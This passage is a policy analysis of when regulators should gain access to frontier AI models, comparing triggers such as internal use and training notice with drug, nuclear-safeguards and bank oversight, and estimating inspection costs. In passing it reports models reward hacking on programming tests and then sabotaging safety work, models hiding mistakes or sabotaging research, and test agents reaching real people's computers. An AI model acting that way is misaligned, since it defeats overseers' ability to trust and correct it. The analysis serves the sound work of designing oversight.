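California's two September laws on auditors may eventually help, but neither currently requires developers to undergo an audit, according to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026). The first creates a voluntary scheme for state-approved auditors, with approval criteria due by 1 May 2027. The second requires auditors to register from 2029. If the legislature adopts the November recommendations that followed from *Executive Order N-9-26* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would have people who could check for themselves when internal use began.

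### Which triggers officials could enforce now

| Trigger | Evidence available in December 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | The launch | Misses models the company never releases |
| Partner release | Contracts and the partners themselves | The company may call it evaluation |
| Company size | Accounts and spending records | Misses a small company with a strong model |
| Training above a compute threshold | Notices to the European Commission; no equivalent federal duty in the United States | Nobody independently counts the operations |
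| Broad internal use | Quarterly summaries in California, and leaks | No agreed date and no routine inspection |
| Material change to a model | The company's own criteria | The company decides what is material |

Officials could enforce an access duty tied to release or company size with existing means. In the United States, a training trigger would need one modest addition, a duty to notify the government of large training runs, backed by reports from data-centre operators. Those reports would work best for companies that rent their chips and whose runs are far above the threshold.

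Governments cannot yet enforce an internal-use trigger against a company that wants to hide when internal use began. The most promising version is the permission test, combined with a requirement that companies preserve their permission records and let inspectors read them. Broader whistleblower protection would help with companies that falsify the records or leave a project out of them.

Because officials would still miss some breaches, penalties have to make up for the low chance of discovery. If officials catch one breach in ten, a fine deters a company only if it exceeds ten times what the company gains by breaking the rule. Kwon and Casper list fines scaled to revenue and personal liability for executives who knowingly misrepresent internal systems. They also suggest restricting a company's external releases until it shows that its internal use complies with the law. A company would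 then have to produce its internal records to launch a product, and officials can see a launch. That would give even the owner of a model like Model 2 a reason to keep honest records, as long as the company had another product to sell.

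## When state access begins for drugs, nuclear plants and banks

Supporters of early access to AI models often argue that other dangerous industries face inspection long before their products reach the market. Kwon and Casper cite nuclear inspectors and drug companies, which must send trial plans to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before and during testing. Banks are another common example. The claim is broadly true, but the rules start at very different points in these industries, and each industry's rules depend on something that AI developers lack or have only in part.

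### Drugs

A company can work on a new drug for years before it has to tell the FDA. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigational New Drug Application* rules, a drug intended only for tests in glassware or on laboratory animals needs no filing. Before it gives the drug to people, the company must file an application and wait 30 days, unless the FDA clears the trial sooner. If the FDA doesn't object within that time, the trial can go ahead.

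The application consists of documents, such as the plan for each study and the results of animal tests. The FDA reviews them and can impose a "clinical hold", which stops a trial from starting or suspends one under way. It can do so if volunteers would face an unreasonable and significant risk, or if the company has supplied too little information to assess it. An official can give the order by telephone and explain it in writing up to 30 days later. According to the FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*, the process gives reviewers "little time to decide".

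Senator Warner's 21-day bill would give officials the AI model itself but no power to delay its release, whereas the FDA receives mostly documents and can stop a drug trial. Drug law is therefore a better precedent for letting officials block a release than for giving them access alone.

The first trial usually comes years before the company applies to sell the drug. It typically involves 20 to 80 people, and later trials involve hundreds or thousands. The rule is workable because a clinical investigation is any experiment that gives a drug to at least one person, which leaves no threshold to argue about. The company, the doctors and the volunteer all know when someone has received a dose.

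### Nuclear plants

In the United States, a company needs permission from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) before it builds a reactor. Traditionally, the company gets a construction permit and later an operating licence. It can instead apply for a combined licence, but the NRC must still confirm that the finished plant meets the agreed criteria before the company loads fuel. Officials therefore see the design before construction and can inspect parts of the plant that concrete will later cover.

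Some details of nuclear licensing may soon change. In July, the NRC proposed a 553-page overhaul of its licensing rules (Patel, 2026, *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*). A separate October rule lets contested hearings start before NRC staff finish their technical review, but it doesn't change the standards for getting a licence, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

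Resident inspectors came much later than licences. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s First-line Nuclear Defenders* dates their first trial to 1974 and their formal adoption to 1977. The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 sped up the programme. By 1981 every operating site had a resident inspector, more than 20 years after American reactors began supplying electricity to the public.

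Each plant now has at least two resident inspectors, who visit control rooms, read operators' logbooks and watch work in progress, according to the NRC. Some arrive before a plant starts running. *Is It Working*, a report by Congress's auditors, describes plans to assign residents to plants still in pre-operational testing. The NRC had chosen residents for two new reactors at Vogtle in Georgia by March 2019 (*Resident Inspectors Chosen for New Vogtle Units*, Occupational Health & Safety, 2019). The first reactor loaded fuel in October 2022.

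An early NRC report to Congress describes resident inspectors who walk around unescorted and find documents themselves. Congress worried that one person might not understand every system, and that daily contact with staff might make inspectors less objective. Critics have raised similar worries about METR's team at Anthropic. The NRC sends specialists to help with technical subjects, and resident inspectors can stay at one site for at most seven years.

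The trigger works because a reactor takes years to build, stays in one place and needs a licence for that site. An inspector with an office at the plant will almost certainly know when it starts up.

### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Its history is the most useful precedent for timing because the agency first set a late starting point for its oversight, then replaced it with an early one.

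Under the original rule, known as Code 3.1, a country normally had to send the agency the design of a new facility at least 180 days before nuclear material first arrived there. Like Executive Order 14409's window for AI models, this period was counted back from a date that the inspected party controlled. Acton (2009), in *Iran Violated International Obligations on Qom Facility*, explains that the rule left the agency too little time to plan inspections.

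After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a worse problem in Iraq, where three large secret facilities were at an advanced stage of construction but contained no nuclear material. According to the *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Additional Protocol*, Iraq had been under no firm obligation to report them yet. Other secret plants were already operating, and an earlier reporting deadline alone would not have exposed a government willing to ignore it.

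In February 1992 the IAEA's board called on countries to report a new facility as soon as they decided to build it, and to send fuller information in stages. A completed questionnaire would be due at least 180 days before construction began. The change had three aims:

- to make it harder for a country to bring a plant into operation without the agency's knowledge;
- to remove doubt about whether the country meant to put the plant under inspection;
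- to give inspectors time to plan.

The new rule also makes an unreported plant evidence of a breach in itself. Under the old rule, a government caught with a half-built secret plant could say that it had intended to report it later. A law requiring notice of large AI training runs would have the same advantage, because officials who discovered an unreported run would not have to prove what the company planned to do with the model.

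Governments raised objections that AI companies could repeat today. Germany, with support from Canada, Cuba and Egypt, argued that it would be hard to tell which information was relevant that early in a project. India and Zaire thought early designs were too trivial to justify the expense of collecting them. Sending the information in stages partly answered both objections.

### How Iran tested the difference

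Iran accepted the new rule, "modified Code 3.1", in February 2003, but announced in March 2007 that it was going back to the old one. On 21 September 2009 it told the IAEA that it was building a uranium enrichment plant at Fordow, near Qom. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) reports Iran's account that construction began in the second half of 2007 and that the plant would start operating in 2011. Satellite images suggested that work had started earlier. Inspectors who visited in October found room for about 3,000 centrifuges but none installed.

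Even by Iran's own dates, its letter was at least 20 months late under the new rule. If nuclear material was due to arrive at the beginning of 2011, the old rule required notice only by July 2010, so the same letter would have been more than nine months early.

The IAEA held that Iran could not change the rule on its own. Iran replied that its parliament had never ratified the new version. Acton calls this argument absurd, since parliament had not ratified the old version either. But in the IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (March 2009), the adviser was more cautious about how serious the breach was. Code 3.1 is part of the technical arrangements under the main safeguards agreement. The agreement itself requires design information only "as early as possible" before material arrives, and the agency had accepted for about 22 years that the 180-day rule satisfied that phrase. The adviser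 therefore found it difficult to call a return to the old timing a breach of the agreement itself. If an AI statute required only "early" access and left the date to guidance, a company could make a similar argument.

Iran also claimed that a later deadline for documents meant later visits, and it refused inspectors access to an unfinished reactor at Arak. The adviser rejected this argument because Code 3.1 governs only when a country must send information. Inspectors have a continuing right to check that information, whatever the stage of construction. An AI law could likewise set separate dates for notice and for testing.

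In 2010 the Security Council ordered Iran to apply the new rule (UN Security Council, 2011). Iran stopped applying it again in February 2021 and has described the rule as a voluntary measure, according to its state news agency, IRNA (2024). By June 2026, among countries with significant nuclear activities and a comprehensive safeguards agreement, only Iran was not applying the rule. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reports that the agency had received no early designs for the reactors Iran had publicly announced.

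Early notice does not guarantee access, either. Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear facilities that day. Seventeen months later the IAEA still didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

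The IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council in September 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), action there is unlikely because Russia and China oppose it. A national government can fine a company or take it to court, which gives it far more power over the company than the IAEA has over a country. Iran's case is therefore better evidence about how to write a trigger than about how hard it would be to enforce one against an AI developer.

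### Banks

A company needs a charter to open a bank in the United States, and examiners can then look into any of its affairs for as long as it operates. Their access isn't tied to individual products. Federal law generally requires a full on-site examination at least once a year, with longer gaps for smaller, healthy banks. Supervisors have long kept dedicated teams at the largest banks all year round. They can see the records and procedures behind each loan, though they don't approve loans individually.

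This works because banks need a licence to operate, so officials always have a list of institutions to examine. The United States has no such licence for training AI models, so a spending threshold like the one Ball and Ramakrishnan propose would have to identify which developers to examine.

Resident examiners can still miss a great deal. JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6 billion on a set of derivatives trades in 2012, although dozens of examiners were stationed at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank's regular reports to its main supervisor had left out the results of the office that made the trades.

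### Where the comparison with AI holds

The last column of the table gives the closest equivalent in AI development, though the matches are rough.

| Field | Trigger | What officials get | What makes it workable | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | Plan for the first human trial | Documents and a power to stop the trial | A human subject | First internal use |
| US nuclear plants | Plan to build | Designs, then inspectors on site | A fixed, licensed site | Start of a large training run |
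| Safeguards, old rule | 180 days before nuclear material arrives | Designs and visits | Material that inspectors can measure | A fixed period before use or release |
| Safeguards, new rule | Decision to build | Designs in stages, and visits | A large construction project | Decision to start a large training run |
| Banks | Charter | Continuous access to records and staff | A licensed company | Developer passes a size threshold |

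Except for the old safeguards rule, these triggers come at or before the point when serious harm first becomes possible. By that standard, access that begins shortly before an AI model's public release is late, because staff have already used the model for real work.

Drug law best supports access at internal use. If developers had to file 30 days before broad internal use, the filing would be due on day 120 of the invented timeline, when pre-training ends. This 30-day wait resembles the fixed wait Anna Wang proposes. The new safeguards rule is a precedent for notice before training. The EU's AI Act already requires such notice in some cases.

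The exemption for laboratory work is harder to apply to AI. A compound in a test tube can't reach anyone outside the laboratory, whereas the Claude models in the 2026 hacking incidents reached other people's computers during tests. Stix and colleagues reviewed the rules for new drugs and reactor research but focused mainly on dangerous pathogens, toxins, new chemicals and pesticides. They consider these closer to AI in how quickly, widely and irreversibly harm can spread. American laboratories must register before they may possess the most dangerous pathogens. An equivalent duty for AI would begin during training, once a checkpoint is worth stealing, and would probably concern security more than testing.

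Officials who test only the model a company has declared could miss a stronger one, as nuclear inspectors missed secret work in Iraq. For about 20 years the IAEA concentrated on the facilities that countries had declared, as the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* explains. At Iraq's Al Tuwaitha research centre, inspectors had routine access only to agreed points in three declared facilities, while Iraq did secret work in other buildings on the same site.

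### Where it fails

Nuclear inspectors can weigh the material they are guarding. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium on 13 June 2025, and stealing ten kilograms would reduce that stock by ten kilograms. Copying an AI model's weights leaves the original unchanged, so an inventory can't reveal the theft.

Nuclear work also leaves physical traces. In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated plutonium only once, but swabs of its equipment showed that it had done so several times. If a company deletes an AI model and the logs of its use, inspectors have no equivalent of those swabs.

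Frequent changes also make AI models harder to compare with drugs. A company can retrain a model every night, whereas a drug's active ingredient normally stays the same from the first trial to the pharmacy, so evidence about it accumulates. Still, drug law allows for more change than the comparison usually suggests. One application can cover several phases of trials, and the company reports later changes through amendments and annual reports. A new trial of a drug already on the market can be exempt from filing unless a different dose or group of patients significantly increases the risk.

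An AI law could take the same approach, but a dangerous change would be harder to recognise than a doubled drug dose, because the effects of a night of fine-tuning may stay hidden.

The overlap between testing, use and development is probably the most serious problem. Drug law separates testing from selling. A company may not sell an experimental drug commercially, and it needs the FDA's permission even to charge trial participants for it. To make money from the drug, the company must eventually show the FDA its evidence, so a secret trial would help it little. An AI developer can profit from a model by using it internally, as Anthropic does with Model 2, without ever having to apply for anything.

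Officials can also have difficulty deciding what to inspect, because a company's internal AI systems depend on one another. Kwon and Casper point out that most conventional rules are written for a separate product with stable boundaries. Banks don't fit that description either, which is one reason bank supervision, and the similar use of embedded assessors, may suit AI developers better than drug trials do.

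### The comparison with ordinary software

Another view is that AI resembles ordinary software, such as word processors and operating systems, which the government generally doesn't inspect before sale, even though a faulty update can ground flights and disrupt hospitals. Users find faults after release, and the maker fixes them, often within days. Courts and regulators deal with any harm afterwards. On this view, an AI model is a general tool whose danger depends on how people use it, and a waiting period for every version would delay safety fixes.

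This is a good argument against approving every update. But officials do examine some software in advance because of what it controls, including programs that help fly airliners and run certain medical devices. The same reasoning supports the permission test for internal use.

Dealing with problems after release also works only if the maker can repair or withdraw the product and somebody notices the harm. A developer cannot repair or withdraw stolen weights, and harm from a model without customers may go unnoticed. The software comparison is therefore most persuasive for routine updates to a model that customers use through the developer's own service, and least persuasive for a powerful model that only the developer's staff can see.

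## What earlier access costs and whom it burdens

Earlier access costs more mainly because the agency has more models to examine, including versions that most of the developer's staff never use and versions that staff use but customers never get. Some expenses stay the same, since the agency needs secure computers and good tests whether a model arrives on day 90 of the invented timeline or on day 195. The added burden falls partly on the agency's testers and partly on the developer.

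### How much testing the agencies can do

CAISI reported in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations. That is an average of a little over one a month in the roughly 30 months since the executive order that led to its creation.

Developers release models faster than that. Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, according to *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* by the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). At that pace, a 30-day window before each release would usually mean two Google models in testing at once. CAISI has agreements with four other companies as well.

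At the $300,000 per embedded evaluator assumed earlier, CAISI's $10 million a year would pay for 33 people and leave nothing for computing. CAISI has also had trouble keeping people. ABC News reports that staff have left and that one director lost the job within days of starting in April. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of the parent institute is now filling in.

AISI has about eight times as much money and more than 100 technical staff, but its capacity can shrink suddenly. After the August incident, in which its test agents acted against real people, it paused its riskiest hacking evaluations and put several teams to work on security. According to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it could not resume most of its testing until the end of September, about eight weeks after it disclosed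 the incident. Under a statute with a 30-day window, a developer that handed over a model in mid-August could have released it in mid-September without facing the paused tests.

In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call AISI's technical staff its most critical asset and warn against overstretching them. They think less emphasis on testing before release would free staff for other work. A law that required several tests of every model would leave fewer staff for that work.

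### Four starting points compared

The table below estimates the work for one developer. It rests on these assumptions:

- The developer brings six models a year into broad internal use and releases four of them, all on the invented timeline.
- A full examination takes four people 15 working days, or 60 evaluator-days. METR's active work on GPT-5 also took three weeks, though the team size here is a guess.
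- Access before release begins 30 days before partner release.
- Checkpoint tests take place every 30 days from day 90 to day 210, for all six models, and each is a full examination.
- Standing access means six residents, as at Anthropic, who each work 220 days a year.
- Updates to a model don't count as new models.

| Access begins | First day of access | Unseen days of internal use | Occasions per year | Evaluator-days per year |
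|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before partner release | Day 165 | 15, but all of them for the two unreleased models | 4 | 240 |
| At broad internal use | Day 150 | 0 | 6 | 360 |
| At checkpoints | Day 90 | 0 | 30 | 1,800 |
| Standing access | Day 0 | 0 | Continuous | 1,320 |

Moving the start of access from release to internal use increases the work by half, and all the extra work is on models that officials would otherwise never see. Moving it from internal use to checkpoints multiplies the work by five. Most of that increase comes from examining the same six models repeatedly.

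Standing access, with staff stationed at the developer, costs as much as 22 full examinations a year. It is cheaper than separate visits if officials want to check more often than that, but staff who spend their days reading logs and talking to engineers can't also run 22 sets of capability tests.

Handling the five companies with CAISI agreements would take between five and six full-time people for testing before release (about $1.6 million in salaries at $300,000 each), about eight for testing at internal use ($2.5 million), 30 for standing access ($9 million) and 41 for checkpoint testing ($12.3 million). On paper, CAISI's present budget would cover either of the first two designs, but standing access would take nearly all of it.

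These averages do not account for models arriving in bunches. Eight people in two teams could finish four examinations in seven weeks. If all of Google's autumn models had needed examination, the other four developers' models would have had to wait or go untested.

The assumption about updates matters even more. Suppose staff use each model for six months and the developer updates it monthly. If every update counts as a new model, testing at internal use rises from six examinations a year to 36, and from 360 evaluator-days to 2,160. This design would then require more work than any other in the table. A legislature that chose internal use as the trigger without defining "new model" would leave the workload uncertain by a factor of six.

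Money is the easier problem to solve. The main supervisor of American national banks gets most of its funding from fees the banks pay, and AI developers could pay in the same way. If five companies split the $9 million for standing access, each would pay $1.8 million, less than 0.2% of the $1 billion in annual AI spending that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest as a threshold.

### Delay to the developer's own work

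Officials can test a copy of the model while training or internal use continues, so a right of access doesn't by itself stop either. The developer mainly loses staff time. Staff have to arrange vetting, devices, workspaces and escorts for residents, and answer their questions for as long as they stay. Charnock and colleagues point out that much of this resembles taking on new employees, and that the work may also produce evidence the company needs for its reports to California.

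A compulsory wait before internal use is more expensive. Take a developer that finishes an updated internal model every 30 days.

| | No wait | 10-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age of the version staff use | 0 to 30 days | 10 to 40 days | 90 to 120 days |
| Finished versions waiting | None | One, for a third of the time | Three |
| New versions a year, if work continues during the wait | 12 | 12 | 12 |
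| New versions a year, if staff must use one before starting the next | 12 | 9 | 3 |

The last two rows differ widely, and real developers fall somewhere between them. The more engineers need to see how staff fare with one version before improving it, the closer a 90-day wait comes to cutting the number of updates by three quarters.

Waiting to use a new model also slows research if the model would have sped it up. Suppose each monthly version makes researchers 5% faster than the last, and work continues during the wait. Under a 10-day rule, research always runs at the speed it would otherwise have reached ten days earlier, which makes it about 2% slower. Under a 90-day rule, it is about 14% slower. A developer would consider the 14% slowdown a heavy burden, while people who fear a loop of models building better models might consider it the purpose of the rule.

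Waiting periods also delay repairs. If staff discover that the current version hides its mistakes, a corrected version would have to wait three months. A sensible rule would let staff return immediately to an older version that had completed its wait, and would shorten the wait for narrow fixes.

A halt during training could cost far more per day. The larger hypothetical run used about 43,000 chips. At an assumed $2 per chip per hour, ten idle days would cost roughly $21 million, unless the company could use the chips for something else. A law that gave the government only access, without the power to stop training, wouldn't impose this cost.

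Early scrutiny may also save some time. Charnock and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the Hugging Face incident "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". Nobody can say whether outsiders would have prevented it, but avoiding one incident of that size could offset the time and money spent on many interviews and escorted visits.

### Secrets

Government access exposes fewer company secrets when a model is close to release. Officials who test a nearly finished model through an interface learn what it can do, much of which customers will soon learn too. Officials may need the training recipe to test a raw checkpoint properly. Those stationed at the company may also see plans and failed experiments, and a competitor could use that information to avoid wasting money.

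The value of a leak depends partly on how early it comes. A rival that learned about a model's new abilities on day 165 would know 30 days before the first partners did, and one that learned on day 90 would know 105 days before them. Many training methods stay secret long after release, so a leak of those could be more valuable than a leak about abilities at any stage.

Charnock and colleagues distinguish written secrets from tacit knowledge, such as how engineers improve an agent or where they think a system is weak. American patent cases offer a good precedent for protecting written secrets. Experts inspect source code on the owner's secured computers, and nobody removes a copy. Physical searches can't detect tacit knowledge, but a waiting period before evaluators can join another developer would protect it, as well as their independence. Some senior US bank examiners already face a one-year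 bar on paid work for banks they have supervised. With strong enough restrictions, an evaluator might be less of a risk than an ordinary employee, who may be free to join a rival directly.

Earlier access also raises the security risk, because it gives thieves more copies or credentials to steal and more time to steal them.

### Experiments that companies might drop

Developers train many exploratory models and abandon most of them. If they had to give the government access to every one, they would have a reason to train fewer, or to keep each just below the threshold that triggers access. The lost research would be hard to measure because nobody records the experiments that developers choose not to run.

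Safety research could suffer more than product development. Researchers deliberately produced a badly behaved model when they taught it to cheat on programming tests, and it then sabotaged safety work. A law that required an examination whenever a checkpoint showed dangerous behaviour would apply to that kind of research first. The law would need to exempt deliberately flawed models, on condition that the company keeps them away from real work.

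The burden would depend on a company's size. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that compulsory audits and evaluations can act as a "tollbooth" for a start-up about to enter the frontier tier, depending on where the threshold is and who pays. A company with 3,000 employees could easily absorb a single examination that takes 20 days of staff time, and even a company with 30 could manage it. But six resident evaluators at a company of 30 would mean one evaluator for every five employees.

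Misleading results add to this burden, since early checkpoints are poor guides to some of a finished model's abilities. With the 5% false-alarm rate used earlier, 150 checkpoint tests a year across five developers would produce seven or eight false alarms if every model were harmless, compared with one from testing before release. If each alarm led to another full examination, the checkpoint programme would need about 450 more evaluator-days, or two extra people. The developers would also have to explain each alarm, perhaps after it had leaked.

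### What release rules have done so far

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* provides the best evidence on regulation and delay. It covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and the same was true of 7% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of 68 such cases mainly to regulation. Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or poor support for a language.

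Data protection law was the main obstacle to release, especially when companies had trained on personal data. Meta had the highest rate, delaying or withholding about 26% of its releases in the EU. Britain never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's capability index at the time. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus while that model ranked highest, though European developers could build on it as soon as American developers could.

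The delays became rarer, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. It suggests that companies had become better at complying and that regulators had clarified the rules. This is mildly encouraging for a duty with a clear date, because companies can plan for that more easily than for an unsettled question about training data.

The study concerns release rules, so it can't show how burdensome access during training or internal use would be. A company can avoid European release rules by keeping a product out of Europe and selling it elsewhere, but to avoid a rule on internal use, it would have to move the work or the staff. GovAI also found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had caused delays, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models became enforceable only in August 2026, after the period the data cover.

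### The British objection

Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal duty to test frontier models before release in a BBC interview on 6 December 2026. *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the main argument, that a country that regulates alone could find it had "lost access to the frontier models". Officials also fear that a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American systems. *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) reports Reynolds as saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) also cites the concentration of frontier development in the United States and China as a reason.

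The wider case against early access is strong. Voluntary agreements already let officials test unreleased models, and a company that trusts the testers may show them more than a statute could demand. Once access is compulsory, the company's lawyers will work out the least it has to provide. The agency would use scarce staff to test early versions that are a poor guide to the finished product, or experiments that the company will soon abandon. If the agency fell behind, companies could end up waiting for its clearance, in effect a licensing system that nobody had voted for. Competitors abroad would keep working without these interruptions. When METR reviewed Anthropic's July models, its best guess was that catastrophic risk was still low, so the benefit of mandatory early access is uncertain, while its burdens would begin immediately.

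Three weeks before the interview, Parliament had heard a different view from its Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in Britain's rules, including the lack of statutory powers for model access and weak controls on training and internal use before release. The committee wants AISI's voluntary relationships protected, but says they don't guarantee access to new models or action when officials and companies disagree about safety. Its chair, Liam Byrne, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain.

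Events in September support both Reynolds and Byrne. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recount that AISI lost early access at the White House's request and regained it after 17 days. Reynolds can point to how easily Britain could be cut off. Byrne can answer that Britain was cut off without having passed any law, so holding back from legislation offers little protection.

Reynolds's objection is strongest against early triggers. Britain can make access a condition of selling a model there, but it has little power over a training run in Texas or a model used only inside a company in San Francisco. The objection is weaker against an American law, because so many of the companies and their staff are in the United States.

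The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks are now emerging earlier, during development. The institute's response is to work with companies on technical practices that might later become formal standards, and it says it isn't seeking to impose requirements.

### Cheaper kinds of early access

Much of the objectors' case is against full testing at every stage, but a law could require less. Notice of a training run takes a few hours to write and reveals little beyond the run's existence. If companies also submitted scores from their own automated checkpoint tests, officials could reserve their staff for the models that had changed most.

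Narrow coverage would also reduce the burden. If the law applied only to the five to ten leading developers, and only to models clearly stronger than the last one officials had tested, it would rarely affect start-ups or monthly updates. However, it could miss a cheap, distilled model from a small company.

Another way to narrow the duty is to require early access only for models that automate AI research. Officials would examine a model before release only if it had permission to launch experiments or generate training data for its successors. If three of the six models in the table had either permission, the work would fall from 360 evaluator-days to 180. For models that staff used only for ordinary tasks, government access would begin at release.

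This narrower version would be no less intrusive. To judge how far a model speeds up research, officials would need the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that there is no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement, so a standard test wouldn't be enough and testers would have to read logs and question researchers. The limit would also leave out other early dangers, such as a model breaking into a stranger's computer during a hacking test, which can happen without the model helping to train another one.

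### Spreading the duties across the stages

A combined design would require notice when training starts and government testing when broad internal use starts, but would let officials hold a model back only at release. Suppose officials fully examine each of the six models at internal use, and four people then spend five working days checking each of the four versions due for release. That comes to 440 evaluator-days a year, compared with 240 for testing only before release. Covering five such developers would take ten testers and cost about $3 million.

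For that money, officials get results much earlier. An examination that starts on day 150 ends around day 171, which leaves 24 days to fix any problems before partner release. If it started on day 165, it would end on day 186 and leave nine days. The second check could then run from day 188 to day 195, the day of partner release, so a company whose model passed would lose no time.

The stages also support one another. Officials who knew about a training run from day 0 could ask in month five whether staff had started using the model, which would make it a little harder for the company to hide when internal use began. The company would also have less to gain from disputing that date, because a test at internal use wouldn't automatically stop the work.

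Two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, largely agree in public that officials should test a model before its release, but they disagree about whether the government should be able to block it. OpenAI's blueprint of June 2026 calls for a compulsory CAISI evaluation before release, without a power to block. Eight days later, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

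The weakness is that officials could test a model during internal use but could hold only its release. If they found on day 171 that the model was sabotaging research, they could warn the company but not stop its staff from using it. A hold on day 195 would protect customers, but the riskier internal use would continue, perhaps for longer than if the release had gone ahead. Officials could not use a hold at all for a model with no planned release, such as Model 2.

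Lawmakers could close part of that gap with a narrower restriction. Until a model had passed its examination, staff could use it for everyday coding but couldn't let it launch training runs or change the company's security settings. This would slow the developer less than a general wait of the same length. It would still restrict internal work, however, and would need a deadline so that a shortage of testers couldn't delay the company's research indefinitely.

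The duties can take effect at different times. Notice requires little more than a form and someone to read it. Testing at the internal-use stage requires about eight more people and a workable definition of a new model. Holding a release requires agreed standards for failure, which barely exist for loss of control or self-improvement. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly criticises OpenAI's blueprint because it would let Congress displace state laws before the federal tests that should replace them were ready. A staged law could make the same mistake if the power to hold a release took effect before CAISI knew what counted as a failing result.
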